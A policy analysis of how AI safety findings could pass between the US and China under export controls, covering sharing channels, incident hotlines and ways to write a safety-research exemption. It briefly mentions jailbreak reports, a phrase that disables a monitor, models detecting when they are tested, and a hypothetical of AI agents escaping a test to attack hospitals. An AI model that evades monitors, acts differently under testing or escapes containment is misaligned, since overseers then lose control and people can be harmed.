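| What the Chinese developer could offer | Could it lawfully send this? |
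|---|---|
| Published papers, code and model weights | Yes |
| Safety test results or an account of an accident | Yes, after removing secrets, important data and undisclosed software flaws |
| Remote access to a closed model for testing | Yes, through an API |
| An unpublished alignment method | Probably, but with a license if it counts as core technology of a covered model |
| A copy of a covered closed model | Only with a license |
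| An undisclosed flaw in the American company's software | Yes, but only to that company |
| An AI tool that finds software flaws | Only with a license, if the tool isn't public |
| An unpublished AI tool that writes malware | No |

An American negotiator would do best to ask for test results, accident reports and remote access. These are among the easiest things for a Chinese developer to provide and the things Americans most lack, since Chinese companies have published so few of their own tests. A demand for unpublished training methods would conflict with both the license rules and the developer's commercial interests. Early warning of flaws in other companies' products would be even harder to get, because in many cases a Chinese developer could not legally agree to it.

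## Through which channels do rival states share safety findings now?

Channels that include both the United States and China mostly carry principles and summaries of published research. Unpublished technical findings, such as a new jailbreak or the results of a joint test, pass mainly through channels that leave China out. An incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 could become an exception, but neither has publicly explained how it will work.

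| Channel | Who takes part | What passes through it | Are both the US and China in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Experts, with an advisory panel that governments nominate | Summaries of published research | Experts from both, but only China's government backed the 2026 edition |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits | Research priorities | Yes, as individuals |
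| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists | Recommendations to governments | Yes, as individuals |
| US-China AI dialogue | Officials | Views on risks and, if plans hold, testing practices | Yes |
| US-China incident channel | Officials | Warnings about serious incidents | Yes, once it works |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government testing bodies | Test methods and results | Only the US |
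| Frontier Model Forum | Large American AI companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous abilities | Only US companies |

An exemption for safety research would mainly affect channels that carry technical findings about how something works or fails, such as which phrase switches off a monitor. It would have less effect on channels that carry principles, which are goals for developers or governments, such as keeping humans in control of weapons.

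### Scientists' reports and meetings

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads it, and more than 100 experts worked on the second full edition, which came out in February 2026. The report summarizes published research, such as evidence that some models can detect when they are being tested, and makes no policy recommendations. About 30 countries and international organizations backed this edition, including China. The US government supported the first edition but declined to back the second, TIME reported. American researchers still contributed.

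A shared summary of the research helps officials debate policy without first arguing about the facts, but a laboratory in Shanghai that already reads that research will learn little from it.

The Singapore Consensus grew out of a conference in April 2025, where researchers from several countries sorted safety research into three groups: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The 2026 edition also lists the research areas in which rivals share an interest. The Consensus may influence what researchers study, but it gives them no new way to share results.

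The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, are small meetings of prominent scientists, including Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In their Shanghai statement of July 2025, they called on governments to create a coordinating body through which national AI safety authorities would exchange information about risks and agree on standard ways to evaluate models. Participants may also tell each other about unpublished work in private, but their public statements contain only recommendations.

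### The dialogue and the incident channel

The Biden administration held one formal meeting with China about AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials from the two countries discussed AI alongside their trade consultations in September 2026. A few days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

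The short official Chinese text, given in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), says the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it next to the White House text, which is equally short and almost identical but refers to "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use this term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

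Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led much of the American work on the U.S.-China channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. The governments haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear which incidents would count as serious and what each side would have to disclose.

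If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and started breaking into American hospitals' computers, a useful alert to Washington might identify the attack as an accident and list the internet addresses the agents were using. The hospitals could then block those addresses, and the US government would be less likely to mistake the accident for an attack by Beijing. But the alert needn't explain why the agents escaped, which other developers would need to know to prevent a similar accident. The channel could therefore make a conflict less likely without spreading much safety research.

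Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* proposes something similar for military AI, with an American view by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese view by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Jiang suggests a military hotline for AI incidents, because one country might mistake the other's automated defensive response to suspicious cyber activity for an attack. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

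The main objection to a hotline is that Chinese officials may not answer it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, points out that they refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Freeman thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days. An automated attack could do most of its damage within minutes. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular notices about minor incidents could help build that habit and would show early on whether anyone answers.

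### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend a November 2024 understanding in which Xi and President Biden endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

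However, Bessent described the new agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only the launch of major operations. The difference matters for systems such as those that shoot down incoming drones without human approval. Before the meeting, Jiang had warned that both countries might use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy, and had asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". The leaders don't seem to have produced one. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

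The leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but no list of them has been published. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Nothing in these accounts suggests they discussed exempting safety research.

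Before the summit, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported a plan to exchange testing practices. This plan is more promising for researchers because it would make the new dialogue the first official US-China channel to carry technical knowledge about AI safety. But *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reported that on November 10 Bessent was still describing the dialogue as something the countries were establishing. The Chinese announcement had promised another exchange in November, but by early December neither government appeared to have published any methods or results from one.

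American officials will have to decide how much to tell China about testing procedures that the White House hasn't made public. If they share only general advice, such as testing a model before release and keeping records, Chinese developers will learn little. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Institutes and companies

Government testing bodies exchange more technical knowledge through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This dropped the word "safety", as the US AI Safety Institute had done when it became the Center for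 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The members have run several joint tests. In one, they tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin, and found that safeguards often worked somewhat less well outside English. The AI systems used to grade the answers were not always reliable, so people who knew the language had to check the grades. A later exercise tested AI agents for problems such as leaking sensitive information. Members can use these findings about how to test in their next evaluations.

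China isn't in the international network of AI safety institutes. In February 2025 it presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to other countries' institutes, but the association is a group of existing organizations rather than a single government laboratory. To admit China, the network would have to decide which of these organizations would join the tests and whether they could keep other members' results confidential.

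The Frontier Model Forum carries the most sensitive information of these channels. In March 2025 its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced an agreement to share information about flaws that could weaken a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access, and abilities that could cause serious harm. A company that discovers a new type of jailbreak can therefore warn its competitors before criminals find it.

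The companies that did not sign include xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and every Chinese developer. Adding Chinese companies would be difficult even if the Forum wanted them. Under China's rules on undisclosed software flaws, Chinese companies could receive warnings but often couldn't send any to the group, and some of the members' warnings would probably reach Chinese intelligence. The Forum publishes some general reports on safety practices, which Chinese developers can read.

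### Has a finding changed practice on the other side?

There seems to be no documented case in which a technical finding passed between the United States and China through these channels and changed what a developer did. The transfers researchers can trace, such as DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI, went through published papers, datasets and models instead.

Two cases come close to sharing safety findings. In May 2024, Z.ai joined American and other companies in signing safety commitments at the Seoul summit, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The companies exchanged principles, and signing didn't require Z.ai to adopt any particular method. Some Chinese developers also became more cautious in the autumn of 2026, but nobody has connected that change to a finding from a particular meeting.

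Some exchanges may have improved safety without anyone reporting it. A Chinese engineer who hears about a failed experiment at a workshop might avoid the same mistake and never mention it, and companies rarely explain where their safety ideas come from. The official channels are also too new to have had much effect. The lack of examples therefore leaves the benefits unproven but doesn't rule them out.

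Channels between allies have a better record. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that American and British government testers had found a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of requests, and that it had restructured part of its safeguards in response. The testers could study the system over a long period and tell its engineers exactly what had gone wrong. No known channel gives American testers similar access to a Chinese developer's systems and engineers, or gives Chinese testers such access to an American developer's.

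### Proposals for new channels

A shared incident database would let developers everywhere learn from accidents. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already runs an incident monitor, but it relies largely on news reports and so misses failures that companies notice and fix in private. A US-China database could also collect reports of those failures, with a short account of what the system did, what the developer thinks caused it and what fixed it. The main objection is that companies would leave out the most useful cases, because a full report might reveal an unrepaired flaw to a rival or give a plaintiff evidence for a lawsuit. Delaying reports until a repair is ready and removing the company's name would help, though competitors could often guess which company it was.

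Joint test exercises could follow the network's example. An American and a Chinese laboratory might download the same public model, give it the same harmless tasks and compare their scores. If the scores differed, they would know that at least one of them was testing badly. Neither would have to reveal a private model or any knowledge about weapons. Critics can reasonably object that this would reveal little about the private models that governments worry about most, and that testing those models would expose them to a rival. But better methods for testing public models often work on private ones too, so the exercise could still be worthwhile.

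Another idea is a neutral institute, perhaps in a country like Singapore or Switzerland, with staff from both sides. It could do its own research and pass urgent findings to developers in both countries. The Shanghai statement's coordinating body would do part of this job. But neither government is likely to let an institute that employs the other's citizens examine its country's best models. Without access to those models, the institute would be limited to the public ones that universities can already study. A more modest alternative is the 40-member scientific panel on AI that the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026, despite American opposition. The panel reviews research and has no laboratory.

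In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. It is meant to coordinate AI rules and help poorer countries use the technology. China's draft export rules would make it easier to share technology with members, so they might eventually share some safety findings through the organization as well. The main objection is that China could use it to promote its own standards and companies in the name of cooperation. Trump's opposition to global regulation also makes American membership unlikely. Without the United States, neither this organization nor the institutes' network, which lacks China, would include both countries.

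## How could an exemption be written?

US export rules already contain three exemptions that resemble what supporters want for AI safety research. They cover warnings about software flaws, work on technical standards, and published encryption code. A fourth, for testing whether AI models could help someone make weapons, has only been proposed.

The weakest of these exemptions is a license exception. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions*, it lets people export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a license. A stronger kind takes information off the Commerce Control List but leaves it subject to the EAR. With either kind, sending the information to an organization on the Entity List can still require a license. The strongest kind puts information outside the EAR, so the Entity List no longer applies. Most unpublished safety research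 is already on no control list, so only this last kind would let an American company send it privately to a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List.

### Warnings about software flaws

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. In 2013 its members agreed to control certain tools for breaking into computers, after activists showed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents (Hinck, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, 2018). The controls covered systems that deliver and direct an attack, and the technical knowledge for developing attack code.

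Security researchers exchange the same knowledge when they warn a software maker about a flaw. When the Commerce Department proposed adopting the controls in 2015, it received almost 300 comments, and many warned that the rule could cripple legitimate research. The department dropped the proposal, and American negotiators asked the other members for narrower wording. They failed in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017.

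Under the new wording, the control on technical knowledge doesn't apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analyzing it with them, in order to fix it. The definition depends on the sender's purpose and on whether the recipient has the job of fixing the flaw, which an official can check. The United States adopted the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), which took effect in March 2022, more than four years after the agreement.

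The same rule created a license exception for the hacking tools themselves. The current text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, allows a private Chinese company to receive such tools to fix a flaw or respond to an attack, but not a Chinese government body, a government-run research institute or anyone acting for the state. Nobody may use the exception if they have reason to know the recipient will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. A written explanation of an attack is easier to send than the tool, because the 2017 exclusion covers explanations sent to government recipients too.

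The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) show how narrow these terms are. Sharing knowledge about attacks for general research doesn't qualify if the recipient isn't responsible for fixing anything. An American who trains a company's security team in a country like China can use the license exception, but needs a license if local officials also attend.

There is little evidence about the rule's effects. The Bureau forecast about 170 extra license applications a year, with total paperwork costs of $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody offered better figures, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2022). The forecast does not count warnings that people decide not to send. Another commenter feared that checking for government ties would discourage Americans from working with foreign researchers who hunt for bugs. The Bureau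 disagreed and kept the requirement.

This wording would work well for a jailbreak report to the developer of the affected model, which is much like vulnerability disclosure. It would suit ordinary research badly, because a scientist who wants a Chinese colleague's opinion on an interpretability result isn't reporting a flaw, and the colleague has nothing to fix.

### Work on technical standards

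In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List. American engineers worked alongside Huawei's on committees that write telecommunications standards, and they could now need a license to share unpublished details there. The department issued a temporary permission and then, in June 2020, a rule that let Americans share certain low-level technology with Huawei in standards organizations.

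That exemption applied only to Huawei and its affiliates. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, American companies stopped sharing information in standards work, partly because other listed companies also took part. Standards bodies began to see the United States as a worse place to hold meetings. A 2022 revision covered many more organizations but still left out more than 400.

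In July 2024 the Commerce Department exempted some standards work from the Export Administration Regulations, regardless of who receives the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Patents and standards-related activity* requires that the technology be unlisted or only lightly controlled, though some encryption and spacecraft technology also qualifies. The standard must also be public or meant to become public. The exemption was still in the regulations in August 2026.

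The history gives stronger evidence that narrow wording did harm than that the 2024 rule helped. Much of this evidence comes from comments by companies and standards groups, which had an interest in fewer restrictions. One organization said it was missing time-sensitive information about cyber threats. Another commenter warned that companies excluded from standards work might not share the security flaws they found.

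This exemption already helps some AI safety work. An American company helping to write a public standard for reporting AI incidents can send unlisted, unpublished material to Huawei or Z.ai for that purpose without an export license, even though both are on the Entity List. The definition of a standard includes any document that provides rules or guidelines "for common and repeated use", so a reusable procedure for testing whether models deceive people might qualify, but a single experiment would not.

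The breadth also creates a loophole. The finished standard has to be public, but the material participants exchange while developing it doesn't. A company could attach a valuable training recipe to a draft standard on "reliable AI" and send it to a listed partner. Officials would then have to show that the recipe had nothing to do with the standard.

One regulation can reuse a definition from another. For example, a federal regulation that defines "joint research" excludes standards work by referring to the EAR's definition, according to CustomsMobile's *Joint research*. Agencies could reuse a good definition of AI safety research in the same way, which would partly solve the problem that no single agency controls every restriction.

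### Published encryption code

Encryption source code that anyone can get is outside the EAR, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*. Until 2021, exporters first had to email the government the code's internet address, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*. Now they have to notify the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which generally means proprietary or unpublished methods. They don't need approval, but they must send the address or a copy of the code to the Commerce Department and, according to the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, to the National Security Agency.

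In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), the department abolished the other notices to reduce the burden on exporters, and said this would still meet its national security goals. Presumably officials had learned little they needed to know from most of the emails.

A similar rule for AI safety could let researchers share a finding as soon as they notified CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. Officials would see what was leaving the country without delaying it. But notice can't prevent harm from a dangerous finding, since the recipient may have it before an official reads the notice. A one-week waiting period would give officials time to object, but it would turn the notice into a form of licensing.

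### A safe harbor for evaluations

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a license exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under ITAR to make it easier for foreign experts to help test whether AI models could assist with biological weapons. Export rules can now require a license at several steps of such a test. The exception and exemption would cover both the tests and the work of fixing the problems they reveal. Bloomfield and colleagues also want the government to solve the same licensing problem for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests.

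Only approved organizations could use the safe harbor. They might have to meet these conditions:

- Foreign participants come from specified low-risk countries.
- The organization has biosecurity procedures and screens its staff.
- It keeps records of its evaluations for the government to inspect.
- It undergoes periodic audits.

The proposal doesn't list the countries or specify how long organizations must keep records. The Australia Group's members would be a natural starting point for the list, because the EAR already treats them more leniently. The retention period could be taken from an existing rule for foreign companies that lawfully hold American technology and show it to employees from third countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, one way to comply is to screen those employees and keep the records for five years or for as long as the person works there, whichever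 is longer. The company must hand over the records on request.

The safe harbor would help a British or Canadian tester but wouldn't allow sharing with China, which US officials are unlikely to call low-risk. It could even discourage contact with Chinese researchers if officials copied the whole screening rule. That rule presumes that an employee with "substantive contacts" in countries such as China, including regular travel and business relationships, might pass technology on. A British evaluator who often attended safety workshops in Beijing might therefore lose access to American tests.

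### Four ways to define what is exempt

An exemption can define its scope by subject, by purpose, by measured effect on capability, or by recipient.

A definition by subject lists exempt fields, such as interpretability and monitoring. Researchers can check the list themselves, so the definition is quick to use. Its main weakness is that a large part of ordinary product development could be relabeled as alignment. A company that wanted to sell a better training recipe abroad could describe it, perhaps accurately, as a method for making models follow instructions reliably.

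An exemption could be defined by purpose, so that it applies to anything someone shares in order to prevent harm. This would cover new kinds of research that no list mentions. But officials can't see a sender's intentions, and a sender can have more than one purpose. For example, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to try to make its model both safer and more useful. The cybersecurity rule reduces this problem because it also depends on who the recipient is, but that works only when somebody has a specific flaw to fix.

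The third approach would exempt research that improves general capability by less than a set amount. This addresses the fear of capability spillover, but somebody would have to measure the improvement. Measuring it on a large model is expensive, and results from a small model may not hold for a large one. The sender could also measure the gain on a convenient model, such as an American one that already uses the method, although a Chinese developer's model might gain a lot from it. With a 2 percent limit, a company could also split one method into five papers that would each pass, even though five gains of just under 2 percent compound to about 10 percent (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.10).

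Even honest measurements would miss the danger of attack knowledge. A phrase that disables a monitor adds nothing to a model's capability.

A definition by recipient exempts sharing with approved people, organizations or countries. It is hard to evade by relabeling the research, because the exemption doesn't depend on content. But the sender can disguise the recipient, for example by using a new company with an address in an approved country. Recipients can also be structured to stay just under ownership limits. The cybersecurity exception treats a utility as partly state-owned if a government holds 25 percent of the voting shares, so a 24 percent stake doesn't count unless the government can appoint most of the board. An approved recipient can also pass the research on to someone who isn't approved, or hire someone who will.

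Sellers may be able to avoid an exemption's limits by relabeling a product so that it qualifies for a different exemption. The 2022 license exception for hacking tools, for example, bars sales to people who will use them for unauthorized break-ins. But a seller could have added encryption to a tool, classified it as an encryption product, and exported it under another exception that had no such limit. The Federal Register doesn't report that anyone did this. The Commerce Department closed the gap in May 2022 by adding the same limit to the encryption exception. Officials drafting an AI exemption would need to check other exemptions for similar gaps.

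Requiring publication would stop most relabeling, since a company wouldn't give a trade secret to all its competitors just to sell it to one customer in China. But US law already exempts research that its authors intend to publish, so an exemption with this condition would add almost nothing. The standards rule is a compromise that requires the final document to be public but lets the working material stay private. An AI exemption that allows more private sharing would carry some risk of relabeling.

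### Five cases

Suppose that a researcher at an American company wants to share five unpublished pieces of work. The table shows which of them each definition would exempt, under these assumptions:

- The subject list includes alignment, interpretability, safeguards and verification, but excludes working attacks and knowledge about weapons.
- The purpose test exempts anything that the researcher shares to prevent harm from AI.
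- The effect test exempts work that improves general performance by less than 2 percent.
- The recipient test exempts sharing with approved organizations in allied countries.

| Work | By subject | By purpose | By effect on capability | By recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, unless it has an immediate use in training | Allies only |
| Training method that makes models more honest | Exempt, even if it also improves performance | Exempt | Only if tests show a small gain | Allies only |
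| Jailbreak report | Exempt without the working attack | Exempt if it goes to someone who can fix the flaw | Exempt, including the attack | Allies only |
| Bioweapon evaluation | Not exempt | Exempt, including dangerous details | Probably exempt, including dangerous details | Approved allied testers only |
| Method for verifying computing use | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Allies only |

An exemption defined by purpose or by effect on general performance would let the researcher send China instructions for making a pathogen, because the bioweapon evaluation has a good purpose and may add little to general performance. Defining the exemption by recipient works well for that evaluation but poorly for verification, which is most useful when rivals share it. It would also prevent the researcher from warning a Chinese developer about a jailbreak in the developer's own model.

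The subject list does best here, but only because it was easy to write for five known cases. It is still too lenient on the honesty method, and a list can become outdated within months. The effect test has a similar problem with the interpretability tool, which might pass today and inspire a more efficient model design next year, as the work on induction heads did.

Officials can combine the definitions, as they did for cybersecurity. One clause could take unlisted monitoring, interpretability and verification methods outside the EAR for any recipient. Another could let anyone report a failure to the affected system's developer, with a copy to CAISI. A third could let approved testers from allied countries work on weapons evaluations. The honesty method would get no new exemption, but the company could still publish it or share it privately with organizations that aren't on the Entity List.

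This combination would handle all five cases reasonably well, but a report to a Chinese developer might soon reach Chinese intelligence. Researchers would also have to work out which clause applied to them, and the Commerce Department received complaints that even its cybersecurity rule was too complicated.

### Who decides, and how fast?

The fastest arrangement is to let researchers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, as the cybersecurity exclusion and the standards exemption do. The sender can share a warning the same day, but can face penalties for misjudging the rule. However, an interpretability researcher may not recognize military or biological information, and researchers who are proud of a result are poor judges of its risks. The 2017 Wassenaar text therefore lets governments check afterwards whether people used the exclusion properly. These checks deter abuse, but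 governments can't use them to recover information that has already been sent.

A laboratory with export lawyers and security staff could approve routine sharing within a day or two under a standing plan and send only difficult cases to the government. But companies also have a commercial interest in these decisions. A company trying to enter a foreign market might approve too much, and one protecting its secrets might blame export law for a refusal it would have made anyway. Small groups would be at a disadvantage because they can't afford the same legal help, as commenters on the standards rule pointed out.

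A government office has less commercial interest, and it can use classified information about the recipient. It is also slower, partly because licensing often involves the State, Defense and Energy departments as well, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed response times for evaluation licenses, which would need a rule for what happens when officials miss the deadline. Automatic approval could let dangerous material through when the office is overloaded, but automatic refusal would mean the deadline achieves little. The rule could be automatic approval for interpretability tools and automatic refusal for pathogen data, which fits Just Security's argument that the most sensitive technologies deserve the strictest compliance standards.

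An outside panel of scientists could understand the research better than most licensing officials and would be less tied to one company. But good candidates often work for AI companies or receive funding from them, and volunteers who meet every few months can't handle urgent warnings. A panel would be more useful for keeping the list of exempt subjects up to date. The Commerce Department already does something similar when it consults the industry members of its advisory committees about guidance. Outside experts also joined the American delegation that renegotiated the Wassenaar controls, and one of them, Katie Moussouris, praised the result as fixing the problems the industry had complained about.

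An exemption can combine these arrangements to put the delay where a mistake would do the most harm. A researcher could send a jailbreak warning at once, a laboratory could approve an interpretability tool, and an official could review a weapons evaluation.

### Could an exemption make other research look forbidden?

If the government exempts monitoring and interpretability research by name, a cautious lawyer may conclude that any other research needs a license. Courts sometimes read a list in a law as excluding whatever it leaves out. A badly worded exemption could therefore make researchers less sure that they can share unlisted work, even though they are already free to share it.

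The Huawei exemption gives this worry some support. After the government allowed sharing with that one listed company, American firms still avoided meetings that other listed companies attended. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* describes uncertainty about whether a technical conversation could become a violation just because listed participants were present. One organization expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that listed companies might attend. But sharing unpublished technology with other listed companies often did require a license, so the firms weren't simply misreading the exemption. The case shows that a narrow exemption can leave people afraid to share, but it only partly supports the idea that such an exemption can make legal research look illegal.

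The exemption could address the problem by stating that research outside the list keeps whatever freedom it had before. The eCFR text of the cybersecurity exception includes a similar reminder that other exceptions may apply when that one doesn't. Such a statement would help in court, but it might not persuade a university compliance office that prefers to refuse when in doubt.

The government could also clarify the law without creating an exemption. When commenters asked the Commerce Department for a broader definition of vulnerability disclosure, it refused because it thought much of the sharing they described was not controlled, and it explained this in a published FAQ. A similar notice could confirm that unlisted alignment and interpretability work normally needs no license. Officials could issue it quickly, and it wouldn't imply that anything else was forbidden. But it wouldn't allow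 any new sharing with organizations on the Entity List, and a later administration could withdraw it just as quickly.

### Writing an exemption into law

An exemption in Commerce Department regulations can't override a restriction that Congress passes. For example, safety work would need its own exceptions in Senator Hawley's bill to separate American and Chinese AI research and in Representative Moolenaar's limits on research funding.

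Two bills from 2024 show what such exceptions might have to cover. The ENFORCE Act, as introduced, would have let the Commerce Department require licenses for exporting AI systems that pose national security risks, and require American AI laboratories to make security checks before working with laboratories linked to China's military. The bill covered systems that someone could "foreseeably" modify to perform dangerous tasks. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objected that this might include ordinary products such as face recognition for airports, and models still in early development. It wanted Congress to focus on the underlying models and on specific dangerous uses.

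A safety exemption would matter more under a law like this than under current rules, because many private models that are on no control list today could need a license. Researchers who need a model's weights would want the exemption to cover the model as well as their findings. That would be hard to grant to partners in China, because anyone who receives the weights for interpretability research could also use them for other purposes.

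The other bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would have extended export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology over a network. It was aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips through cloud services. But safety researchers also rent computing power, and they often test models on a developer's servers. An exemption that covered only "sending" or "transferring" research might not help a foreign evaluator who never receives a copy, so the text would have to mention remote access.
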